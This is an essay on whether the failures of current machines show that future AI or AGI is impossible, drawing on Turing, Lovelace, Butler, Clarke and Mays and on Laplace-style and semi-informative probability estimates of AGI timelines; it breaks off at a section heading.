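# Can the limits of today's machines show that future artificial intelligence is impossible?

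## What "impossible" can mean in a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines, nearly all of them computer programs, that do work people otherwise do by thinking, and also the field that builds them. People have long disagreed about how capable such machines could become. One side argues that because machines fail at some task today, they will always fail at it, and so human beings cannot become obsolete. The step from present failure to permanent failure is the argument from present limits. The novelist Samuel Butler, the mathematician Alan Turing and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke all objected to it, but people still use it. People on the other side are prone to a different error, which is to conclude that something will happen because nobody has shown it to be impossible.

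A few terms recur in the dispute. Most current AI systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Researchers score these systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though some authors set the standard higher or lower. Human obsolescence means that machines have made human work or judgement unnecessary. Work and judgement are different things, so anyone who uses the phrase should say exactly what they mean by it.

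The word that causes most trouble, though, is "cannot".

### Four claims that share a word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be or could not have been, each apparently true for a different reason. Nothing can travel faster than light, because the laws of nature rule it out. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him. The same "cannot" can also be true in one sense and false in another. The palace doors were unlocked, so Caesar could have left, but he had promised to meet Cleopatra there, so in another sense he could not. Forecasts about technology mainly use four of these senses.

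A round square is a contradiction, because every point on the edge of a round figure is equally far from the centre, while a square's corners are farther out than the middles of its sides. Showing this takes no experiment. The standard definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a claim is logically possible if and only if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Someone can refute a charge of contradiction by describing the thing consistently, which often means showing that a word in the description implies less than the objector assumed, or by producing the thing, since whatever exists is possible.

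Something is *impossible in principle* if logic or physical law rules it out, and it stays impossible whatever anyone later learns or builds. A perpetual motion machine, which would do work for ever with no supply of energy, involves no contradiction, but it would violate the conservation of energy, a law that physicists established by observation. The claim that nobody can build one is therefore only as strong as the law and the reasoning that applies it to the machine. To refute the claim, someone would have to show by experiment that energy can be created, or show that the law does not apply to the device in question, so an impossibility claim can fail even when the law it cites is correct.

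Powered flight, by contrast, was *not yet feasible* in 1850. Something is not yet feasible when it is beyond present knowledge and tools, but nobody has shown that logic or physical law rules it out. Birds flew, so no law of physics prevented a heavy body from staying in the air. Engineers lacked an engine light enough for the power it delivered, and most of the knowledge needed to steer and balance a flying machine with a person aboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* makes the same distinction when it separates theoretical physical possibility from technological possibility. A claim that something is not yet feasible always applies to a particular time, even if the speaker doesn't state it. The Wright brothers' flight in 1903 refuted "nobody will ever fly under power", but not "nobody can do it in 1850", which is still true. To refute that, a historian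 would have to show that engineers in 1850 already had what they needed.

"Impossible" can also mean simply that nobody will have done X by the end of a given year. Only an instance of X before the deadline would refute this claim. It can come true for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as the money running out or nobody caring to try.

These claims can be ordered by strength. If a machine is contradictory, no physical law could permit it. If physical law forbids a machine, no engineer will build it. If nobody can build a machine before 2050, nobody will have built it by 2050. None of these implications holds in reverse. If nobody has built the machine by 2050, the dated claim will be confirmed, but physical law may or may not be the reason. Building the machine would disprove both the claim that it was contradictory and the claim that physical law forbade it.

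### Possible, probable, and by when

When we call an event possible, we say very little about whether it will happen. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but the probability is about 1 in 10^30, which is too low to plan for.

A probability for an open-ended event means little without a time period. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any year, if it has not already arrived. The probability that it arrives within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10 per cent over ten years, 39 per cent over fifty and 63 per cent over a hundred. The forecaster should therefore answer "probably not" for the next fifty years and "probably" for the next hundred, without any change of opinion. Two people who argue over whether a machine "will" do something may differ only in the period they have in mind.

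Different evidence also counts against each kind of claim. A single instance disproves a claim that something is impossible, and a predicted date turns out right or wrong. But a probability strictly between zero and one is compatible with either outcome, so a person who gave the invention a 10 per cent chance was not wrong merely because it arrived. The usual check is to collect many forecasts from the same person and see whether the events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. In ordinary speech, people often say "it can't happen" when they mean "I think it very unlikely", which is a claim about probability.

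### "Possible for all we know"

When people call something possible, they are sometimes describing someone's information. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. In *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2001), David Chalmers defines P as epistemically possible for a person when, for all that person knows, P might be true.

Something can be possible as far as anyone knows but impossible in fact, and mathematics gives the clearest examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* uses Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even whole number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. As long as nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, it is correct to say that it may be true and that it may be false. Yet on the usual view, mathematical truths hold necessarily, so one of those two outcomes is mathematically impossible.

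One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero and, through that, how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while working with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, he had obtained the result on 16 November but waited to announce it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct on 21 November.

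On 18 November, a number theorist could correctly say that the hypothesis might be false for all anyone had published. A week later the same remark would have been wrong, because the available information had changed, although the zeros of the function had not. In the days between, Alpöge had evidence that his colleagues lacked, so "for all I know, it might be false" was fair for them to say but much less fair for him. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had widely assumed the hypothesis to be true for decades, so the old "might" never meant that the chances were even.

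The same gap exists outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which gold must have atomic number 79, because a substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold. Before scientists established gold's atomic number, nobody could rule out 78, even though, on this view, 78 was never possible. Similarly, a machine that nobody has shown to be impossible may be possible in principle, or there may be an obstacle that nobody has found.

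Not knowing that something is false does not always justify saying that it might be true. In a 1967 example reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Hacking imagines the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and concludes that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody on board knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judges that the mate's statement was false. On one account of the case, whether something is possible depends on what people could readily find out as well as on what they already know. Someone who says that perpetual motion is possible for all he knows is describing only his own knowledge of physics.

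### One sentence, four readings

"A machine cannot do original mathematics" is a good sentence to try this on, because the evidence of 2026 bears on it so directly.

| Reading | What the speaker is then claiming | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Nothing that a machine produces could count as original mathematics | A consistent description of a machine doing it, or an instance |
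| Physical law | No machine that obeys the laws of physics could do it | An instance, or proof that the supposed law does not apply |
| Not yet feasible | In a given year, nobody has the knowledge and tools to make a machine do it | Proof that the tools of that year were enough |
| Not by a date | No machine will have done it by the end of a given year | An instance before the year ends |

Early in the year, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel used ChatGPT-5.2 to prove a conjecture that two mathematicians had proposed in 2024. The proof took seven chat sessions and four versions, and the researchers checked the logic themselves. One of them, Vincent Ginis, said in SciTechDaily's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Has Solved an Unproven Math Problem* that the work refuted the idea that such systems can only reformulate their training data.

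A stronger case came in May, when OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that no arrangement produces substantially more of these pairs than grid-like ones. The model used tools from algebraic number theory to find arrangements that do. ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* reported minimal human intervention after the initial prompt. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found interesting in itself. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal if a human had submitted it. In July, OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by another of its models, as Howlett (2026) reported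 in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

Anyone who held that physical law forbids a machine to do original mathematics now has to deny either that the Erdős result is original mathematics or that a machine produced it. Some people take the first option, with some justification. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, holds that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that the Riemann proof does not answer it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, another Fields medallist, pointed out that no human being yet fully understands the proof. Neither man was arguing that machine mathematics is a contradiction. A sceptic who went further, and made human understanding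 part of the meaning of "mathematics", would have a claim that no theorem could refute, but it would no longer predict which theorems machines will prove.

The Lean check is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show who had the ideas. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small core program tests whether each step in the roughly 17 million lines of the Riemann proof follows from basic axioms, and versions of that core in several programming languages guard against a bug in any one of them. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role through repeated attempts with Claude, whereas almost all of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a simple prompt. The less famous Erdős result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a machine *on its own* cannot do original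 mathematics.

These results are all consistent with the claim that the task was not yet feasible a few years earlier. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that when ChatGPT was new, Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, asked it for help with a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis and it declined. The refusal was decent evidence about that program in that year, and the events of 2026 don't change that. It is harder to say how much the refusal revealed about later programs.

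The same column reports that in October 2026 Tao surmised that nobody should expect a solution before 2050. It is an opinion piece and paraphrases him, so his exact words are uncertain, and they matter. If he said "There will be no proof before 2050", the proof refuted him about a month later. If he said "I do not expect one before 2050", he was stating a probability, and the proof made his estimate look poor without strictly refuting it. In neither case did he claim that machines could not solve the problem, since he reportedly expected people and a new kind of AI to solve it together. If the proof had arrived in 2051, his date would have held, but a sceptic who thought this impossible in principle would have been just as wrong.

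All of this concerns mathematics. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. The claim that a machine cannot plan a wedding could use "cannot" in any of the four senses, and the Riemann proof does not show whether the claim is true in any of them.

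## The inference from today's machines to all machines

Suppose that no machine can yet plan a wedding. Someone who concludes that no machine ever will needs a second premise to get there:

1. No machine so far does X.
2. What holds of every machine observed so far holds of machines in general.
3. Therefore no machine will ever do X.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The first premise may be false because the speaker has not heard of the latest machine, or X may be so vague that nobody could tell whether a machine had done it. Often, though, both sides accept the first premise and disagree about the second.

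The second premise is false as a general rule. Before a machine first wove cloth or added up a column of figures, no machine had ever done so, and the rule would have implied that none ever would. The same is true of every other ability that machines have gained.

A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to think that this particular failing will persist in later machines when so many others did not. People who use the argument seldom give one. Alan Turing had a theory about why they feel no need to.

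### A large sample from one period

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do anything really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were unconsciously generalising from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime. They are ugly, each has one narrow purpose and is useless for even a slightly different one, and none of them does many different things. Turing wrote that the man naturally concludes that all machines must be like this. He compared this to the way a burnt child unconsciously generalises when avoiding fire.

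Turing had seen people judge a new kind of machine by the ones they knew. A few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, they refused to believe a description of what such a machine could do unless they also heard how it worked.

He also thought those machines were so limited because most of them could store very little. He measured storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A wheel that clicks through three positions has three states and a capacity of about 1.6. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, had a capacity of about 165,000, and so about 2^165,000 possible states. Turing thought that complaints about machines' lack of variety were really about their lack of storage, and engineers can add storage. He guessed that a capacity of 10^9 would be enough for his imitation game, in which a machine tries to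 pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Reaching that capacity would only require more storage, about 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had.

This argument is a little hasty. A machine needs more than a small store to behave in many different ways, but a huge store full of random digits will not make it do anything useful. Turing knew that, and he wrote that the problem was mainly one of programming. Nobody could promise that simply adding more of some resource would bring progress in programming.

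He compared people who make this inference to English children, most of whom, he said, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He concluded that an induction of this kind needs observations from a very large part of space and time. A child in an English town may have heard hundreds of people speak, and hearing a hundred more there would not correct the mistake, but one trip to Calais would. Similarly, someone who has seen thousands of machines has seen only machines built with the materials and methods of one period, and the question is about machines from a later one.

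Turing did not think induction explained every item on the list, and he answered some separately. He replied to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a part breaks and the machine does something its designer did not intend. Philosophers usually have in mind an ideal machine whose parts never break, which by definition makes no errors of functioning. An error of conclusion happens when a machine's output has a meaning and is false. A machine in perfect working order could still make this kind of error, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1", and a machine that drew conclusions by induction would be bound to get some wrong, as people do. To the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought, Turing replied that a computer can help write its own programs or predict what would happen if someone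 altered its structure.

Turing also noticed that many objectors did not change their minds when someone described a method by which a machine could do X. They felt that the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base". He took these people to be making a disguised claim about consciousness. If he was right, they were not generalising from past machines, and a better machine would not have persuaded them.

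This account of why people believe that machines will never do X doesn't show that they are mistaken, since bad reasoning can lead to a true belief. But if Turing was right, the many feeble machines people had seen were much weaker evidence for that belief than they seemed.

### What Lovelace had evidence for

The last disability on Turing's list, the inability to do anything really new, goes back at least to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She said that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. People have quoted this ever since as a verdict on computers in general.

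Lovelace's claim was about a design and was not an induction from observed machines, because she had none to observe. Babbage never completed the Analytical Engine, and nobody ever built a full-scale version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. She thought well enough of the design to suggest that the Engine might compose elaborate pieces of music.

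The physicist Douglas Hartree brought Lovelace's remark into the argument about electronic computers. He wrote to The Times in November 1946 to protest against the phrase "electronic brain", and returned to the subject in a 1949 book, which Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*, a history of the debates behind Turing's paper. Hartree wrote that the phrase would suggest to the layman that such equipment could think for itself, "whereas this is just what it cannot do". He argued that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, and that the machine follows their instructions exactly. He added that Lovelace had made the point a hundred years earlier.

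Hartree added that his claim did not rule out building electronic equipment that would think for itself or learn. He called the question of whether this was possible in principle "stimulating and exciting". He was saying only that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem able to do either.

Turing quoted this qualification and thoroughly agreed with it. He read Hartree as saying only that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe the machines of her day had originality, not that they lacked it. Turing suggested that the Analytical Engine may in a sense have had it. The Engine was a general-purpose digital computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any machine that moves between distinct states. If any such machine can originate something, such an Engine could have done so too. Lovelace and Babbage probably never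 thought of this argument, and Turing added that they had no obligation to claim everything they could have claimed.

Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* describes Hartree as using Lovelace's notes to play down the abilities that Turing expected of computers. In a 1946 newspaper interview, Hartree denied that the computer Turing was designing could ever be a complete substitute for the human brain, and he warned that the fashion for disparaging human reason led straight to Nazism. He still left the question about later machines open in his book, which is more telling given his earlier skepticism.

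Turing had given his own answer in a 1947 lecture. He accepted that people had treated computers as slaves, giving them only jobs that someone had worked out in detail. "Up till the present machines have only been used in this way," he said, and then asked whether they always had to be. He proposed a machine that could alter its own instructions and so learn from experience.

Lovelace's remark can also be read as a claim that any machine that runs on instructions can produce only what someone has already put into it. This version is harder to answer, since it is about the nature of programs and doesn't depend on evidence from past machines. Turing thought it rested on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A person can write every line of a program and have no idea what it will do. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer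 that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what its reply would be to a number they had not tried. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

A critic may reply that surprising people is not the same as originating something, and Turing did not expect to silence such critics. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what their teachers taught them.

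### Molluscs and buggy whips

Long before electronic computers, Samuel Butler attacked the second premise with a different argument. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery after one of them wrote a treatise on what machines might become. The narrator translates the treatise, beginning in *The Book of the Machines* (reprinted by Standard Ebooks). Its writer admits that machines have little consciousness now but does not find this reassuring, because "a mollusc has not much consciousness" either. If evolution is true, humans descend from creatures that had little or none. At one time, then, no living thing had a human mind, but it would have been false to conclude that none ever would.

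He also imagines someone with no knowledge of physical science looking at the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. That observer would surely have said that nothing conscious could ever come out of it.

The author writes, "I fear none of the existing machines," but he worries about how fast they are turning into something else. He grants that a machine copes badly when its normal action is disturbed. In *The Machines*, the concluding chapter in the Standard Ebooks text, he answers that machines are still in their infancy, and that an oyster copes only with the emergencies it is likely to meet.

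Butler himself called the theory absurd. He wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 that he had worked it out for fun, to show "how easy it is to be plausible" with a little ingenuity and distortion. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). He was anxious not to seem to mock Darwin, which gave him a motive to make light of the chapters, but he described them similarly in public. His preface to the second edition, also in Standard Ebooks, presents them as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

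He disowned the theory that machines are about to supplant humanity. The point about the mollusc is much smaller, and it still holds even though it was part of a joke. It shows that a low level of some ability at one time does not by itself limit what comes later.

Butler's analogy does not show that machines will, or even can, become conscious. Some ancient creatures with very simple nervous systems had human descendants, but others had descendants that are oysters, and progress seems to be the rule only if we look at the first group. Living things also changed through reproduction, with variation and natural selection, whereas machines change when people redesign them. The treatise's author knows that machines' apparent lack of a reproductive system is a difficulty, and promises to explain it away. The observer of the cooling earth is wrong partly because Butler has made him ignorant, so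 the example counts against confident verdicts from people who know no physics, but not against informed ones. And when the author argues from machines' progress in the last thousand years to what they will become in twenty million, he too relies on induction, assuming that machines will go on improving because they have improved quickly so far.

Butler also presents a rival view through a second Erewhonian writer, who holds that machines are detachable human limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. This writer expects the same machines to extend people rather than replace them. Analogies are easy to make, and the present state of machines does not show which of these two is right.

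By 1968, people commonly joked about computers that sent out bills for $1,000,000,004.95 or threatened to sue over an unpaid debt of $0.00. In *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay published in Playboy that year, Arthur C. Clarke wrote that the obvious inferiority of these machines had given people "a false sense of security". He compared it to that of a buggy-whip maker in 1900 who felt cheered every time he passed a broken-down car.

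The whip maker was right that cars often broke down, but his trade depended on whether they would become reliable and cheap enough for most people to buy, and roadside breakdowns were weak evidence about that. The billing stories are even weaker evidence about future machines. Clarke says that almost all of these blunders were programmers' oversights, and better programmers would have avoided them on the same machines.

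The buggy-whip comparison favors Clarke's side a little because we already know that cars replaced carriages. A coachbuilder who saw a steam carriage break down in the 1830s could have concluded that his trade was safe and been right for the rest of his working life. A breakdown looks much the same whether the technology is about to succeed or will stay a curiosity for decades. Clarke also claimed more than that present deficiencies prove little. He conceded that nobody was near to building a machine that could hold a wide-ranging conversation, but he still declared that the "rabid fringe" who believed in thinking machines would be right in the long run. He needed other reasons for that prediction, and the one he offered, that the brain is itself a kind of machine, has to be judged separately from the comparison.

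### When the induction is sound

It can still be reasonable to generalise about machines. An engineer in 1800 who inspected every steam engine then at work would have found that all of them gave off waste heat, and that all of them were far too heavy for their power to lift themselves into the air. His evidence for the two generalisations would have been equally good, because both were based on the same engines and neither had any exceptions.

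Every engine that runs on heat wastes some of it, including kinds that nobody had thought of in 1800, because this follows from the second law of thermodynamics. The engines of 1800 were also heavy, but that was because of how people built them, and engineers later found lighter ways to burn fuel.

An argument from present limits is sound when the failure follows from something every machine must have, rather than from a design that someone can change. A record of failures usually doesn't show which is the cause, but it is more informative when the machines differ in many ways. If machines with different amounts of memory, materials and methods all fail at X in the same way, those differences are unlikely to explain the failure, and something the machines share is a more likely cause. The computers of 1950 were few and new, and all of them had small memories, so they could hardly show what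 a machine with a large memory would do.

Some limits can be proved without studying a sample of machines. Turing proved in the 1930s that every digital computer has questions it cannot answer correctly, however much storage and time it has. For example, if a computer is given a description of a certain machine closely related to itself and asked whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question, it will either answer wrongly or never reply. The proof depends only on what a digital computer is, so it also covers computers that nobody has built yet.

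Turing showed that for each computer there is some question it cannot answer, but he noted that another computer may be able to answer it. His result therefore does not by itself identify a task that no machine will ever do.

### The argument at its strongest

The best early case against Turing came from W. Mays, a philosopher and colleague of his at Manchester. *Can Machines Think?*, Mays's reply to Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, contains several objections that have little to do with generalizing from a small sample of machines.

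One argument depends on the definition of "machine". The Oxford English Dictionary then defined a machine as a combination of moving parts, "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". By that definition, a thinking machine is close to a contradiction. Mays accepted that if a machine could perform this or that human function, it would no longer be what people meant by a machine, and he suggested that "robot" or "artifice" might be a better name. But the choice of name doesn't help predict whether such a thing will exist or what it will be able to do.

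Mays had a better objection, about how a result is produced. A machine might do an intelligence test faster than any schoolchild, he wrote, but nobody would seriously call it intelligent, just as nobody would credit a man with judgement for picking the Derby winner with a pin. The comparison is imperfect because the machine, unlike the pin, would keep succeeding. The objection is still serious if X is an inner state, such as understanding or enjoyment. It is much weaker if X is a task, such as planning a wedding, because doing the task without insight still counts as doing it.

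Mays's most useful point for a sceptic was about physical limits. He cited Kant's warning that the logical possibility of a thing does not show that it could really exist. An elephant with wings involves no contradiction, but there may be good physical reasons why there are none. Mays believed, though he said he might be mistaken, that engineers were already finding a limit to the useful size of a computer. He also quoted the historian Lewis Mumford, who thought that the printing press and the water turbine had already reached the limit of their development. A kind of machine can stop improving, and computers are not necessarily an exception.

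From materials like these a sceptic can build something much better than the three-line argument:

1. Machines of many different designs have all failed at X, although people have tried hard.
2. The best explanation is some feature F that all of them share.
3. Anything we could call a machine, or could ever build, will have F too.
4. Therefore no machine will do X.

This argument gives a reason why the failure should last, and other people can examine that reason. It does not assume that whatever is true of past machines is true of all machines. The argument's success depends on finding an F that prevents X and that no later design could remove.

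The limit on size is a plausible F for the computers Mays knew, which used large, hot valves. Engineers removed it by making the parts smaller. (Butler's Erewhonian had expected the largest machines to shrink, as clocks had shrunk into watches.)

Mays's other candidates are harder to remove. He argued that a computer only follows rules that a person has given it, and that if another machine writes the program, a person must have programmed that machine or an earlier one. Here he quoted Hartree's sentence about the designer and operator doing all the thinking beforehand, but left out the qualification that follows it. Every chain of programs may well begin with a person, but that doesn't settle what the later programs can do. Every mathematician had teachers, and some mathematicians prove things their teachers could not.

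Mays also drew on psychologists and physiologists who held that people think in wholes rather than in separate parts, and that the nervous system works as a single organic system. Even if they were right about the brain, it would not follow that a machine must work the same way to get the same results. Turing also thought that a computer might be able to simulate the brain itself. In a letter of about June 1951, which Gonçalves (2024) printed in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, he argued that if people can describe a neuron's behaviour in terms of probabilities, then a large and fast enough computer can in principle calculate samples of what a mechanism made of neurons would do.

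To show that machines will never do a task, a sceptic has to find a feature of machines that is both permanent and an obstacle to that task. In 1950, small memories and bulky valves held computers back, but engineers could change them. Rule-following was permanent, at least in digital computers, but nobody had shown that it prevented any of the tasks in dispute.

Mays left open what engineers would manage to build. He answered that "we just do not know" whether a computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program could play the imitation game well. Turing expected that one could, but he allowed in a letter that it might need more storage than anyone would ever have, or that people might have the storage and never find the program.

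## How much a record of failure proves

Neither Turing nor Mays could be certain what later engineers would build. Someone in that position should still become more doubtful as attempts fail. How much more depends on how likely success was to have come by now, if it was ever going to come.

Suppose a woman has lost a ring and thinks it is equally likely to be in a chest of ten drawers or gone for good. If it is in the chest, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. She opens one drawer and finds nothing. The chest started with 50 chances in 100, and the empty drawer accounted for 5 of them, so 45 remain for the chest and 50 for the ring being gone. The probability that the ring is in the chest is now 45/95, or about 47 per cent. If she opens nine drawers and finds nothing, only 5 chances remain for the chest, and the probability falls to 5/55, or about 9 per cent.

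The same arithmetic applies to a task X that no machine has yet done. Let *a* be the prior probability that X is achievable, meaning that people will get a machine to do it sooner or later if they keep trying. Let *q* be the chance that they would have succeeded by now if X is achievable. If X is not achievable, they were certain to fail. Bayes' rule, which turns a prior probability into a posterior one, then gives:

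probability that X is achievable, given no success so far = *a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)]

If *a* is 50 per cent, the answer is about 47 per cent when *q* is 10 per cent and about 9 per cent when *q* is 90 per cent. The record is the same in both cases, since no machine has done X. Researchers have been trying for seventy years, but that doesn't establish how many possibilities there are to search.

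The value of *q* is hard to estimate because it depends on how difficult X is, which nobody knows in advance. One way around this is to treat the difficulty as unknown and estimate it gradually from the failures.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of a sunrise, and assumed that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial (a uniform prior). Under these assumptions, the probability of another sunrise after *N* in a row is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After three sunrises, the probability is 4/5, whereas using the proportion of past successes would give certainty.

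A run of failures works the same way in reverse. If *p* is the chance of success in each trial, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Low values of *p* make such a run more likely, so they gain weight as the failures accumulate. The average of *p*, with each value weighted in this way, is:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

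Let X be AGI, and let each year of research be a trial. People usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 there had been seventy trials without success. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next twenty years fail is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91

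Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves a 71/91 chance of failure in all twenty years. The chance of success within twenty years is therefore 20/91, or about 22 per cent.

Laplace's rule still gives a substantial chance of AGI after seventy years of failure because it starts out far too optimistic. As Tom Davidson pointed out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and someone could have known that in 1956. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of success within the first ten years is 83 per cent, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99 per cent.

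### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He defined AGI more strictly than many people do, as one or more programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He kept Laplace's method of updating but chose the starting probability himself, using common sense and the history of other technologies. He called the result a semi-informative prior.

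If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is:

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The larger *v* is, the more slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Suppose the first-year chance is 1/100 and a hundred years then pass without success. With *v* at 10, the chance for the next year is 1/110, which Davidson thought too small a drop. With *v* at 0.1, it is 1/1100, which he thought far too large a drop. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

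If *v* is 1, a first-year chance of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years. Seventy failures lower the annual chance by about a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas they lower Laplace's from 1/2 to 1/72. By the same cancelling as before, the chance that the next twenty years all fail is then 369/389, so the chance of success in that time is 20/389, or about 5 per cent.

The figure of 1/300 comes mainly from a comparison with other ambitious goals in science. Davidson listed eleven that were achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he lowered the odds and assumed a 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society, which suggested a chance below 1/130, and how quickly mathematicians settle notable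 conjectures, which suggested about 1/170. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

### If success may be impossible

So far the calculations have assumed that AGI will arrive eventually if people go on trying. Suppose instead that there was a 10 per cent chance from the outset that it never could, whether because of a law of physics or because of a practical barrier that nobody ever gets past. Bayes' rule then needs the chance of seventy straight failures in the case where AGI is possible. Under Laplace's uniform prior, this is:

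1/2 × 2/3 × … × 70/71 = 1/71

If AGI is impossible, the seventy failures were certain, so the probability that it is impossible rises from 10 per cent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/71), or about 89 per cent. A forecaster who starts with a first-year chance of 1/300 expects decades of failure even if AGI is possible, and gives seventy failures a chance of 299/369, or about 81 per cent. The probability of impossibility then rises only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81), or about 12 per cent.

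The table repeats these calculations for other starting points, keeping *v* at 1. The third column gives the results if AGI is possible, and the last column allows for the chance that it is not.

| First-year chance | Chance of seventy failures if AGI is possible | Success in the next twenty years if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, up from 10% | Success in the next twenty years, all told |
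|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 22% | 89% | 2.5% |
| 1/50 | 41% | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 11% | 16% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 5% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 1.8% | 11% | 1.6% |

A record of failure is strong evidence that AGI is impossible only for someone who expected early success. The forecaster in the top row starts as the most optimistic of the five and ends almost convinced that AGI is impossible. Davidson, who ran a similar calculation with a 20 per cent prior on impossibility, considered jumps of this size implausible and took them as a strong reason to start below 1/20.

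The forecaster in the bottom row gives AGI less than a 2 per cent chance in the next twenty years, mainly because she believed before anyone began that it would probably take about a thousand years. The seventy failures have lowered her annual chance only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. She may have had good reasons for her initial belief, but she cannot cite the record of failure as her main evidence. Davidson reached the same conclusion about forecasts for 2036. In his framework, the failures alone could not justify a probability much below 5 per cent. Their main effect was to rule out great confidence that AGI would arrive soon.

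This is a problem for the argument from present limits, which works only if "never" is close to certain. Only the top row comes near that, and to rely on it a sceptic would have to say that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year of the Dartmouth meeting.

### What counts as an attempt

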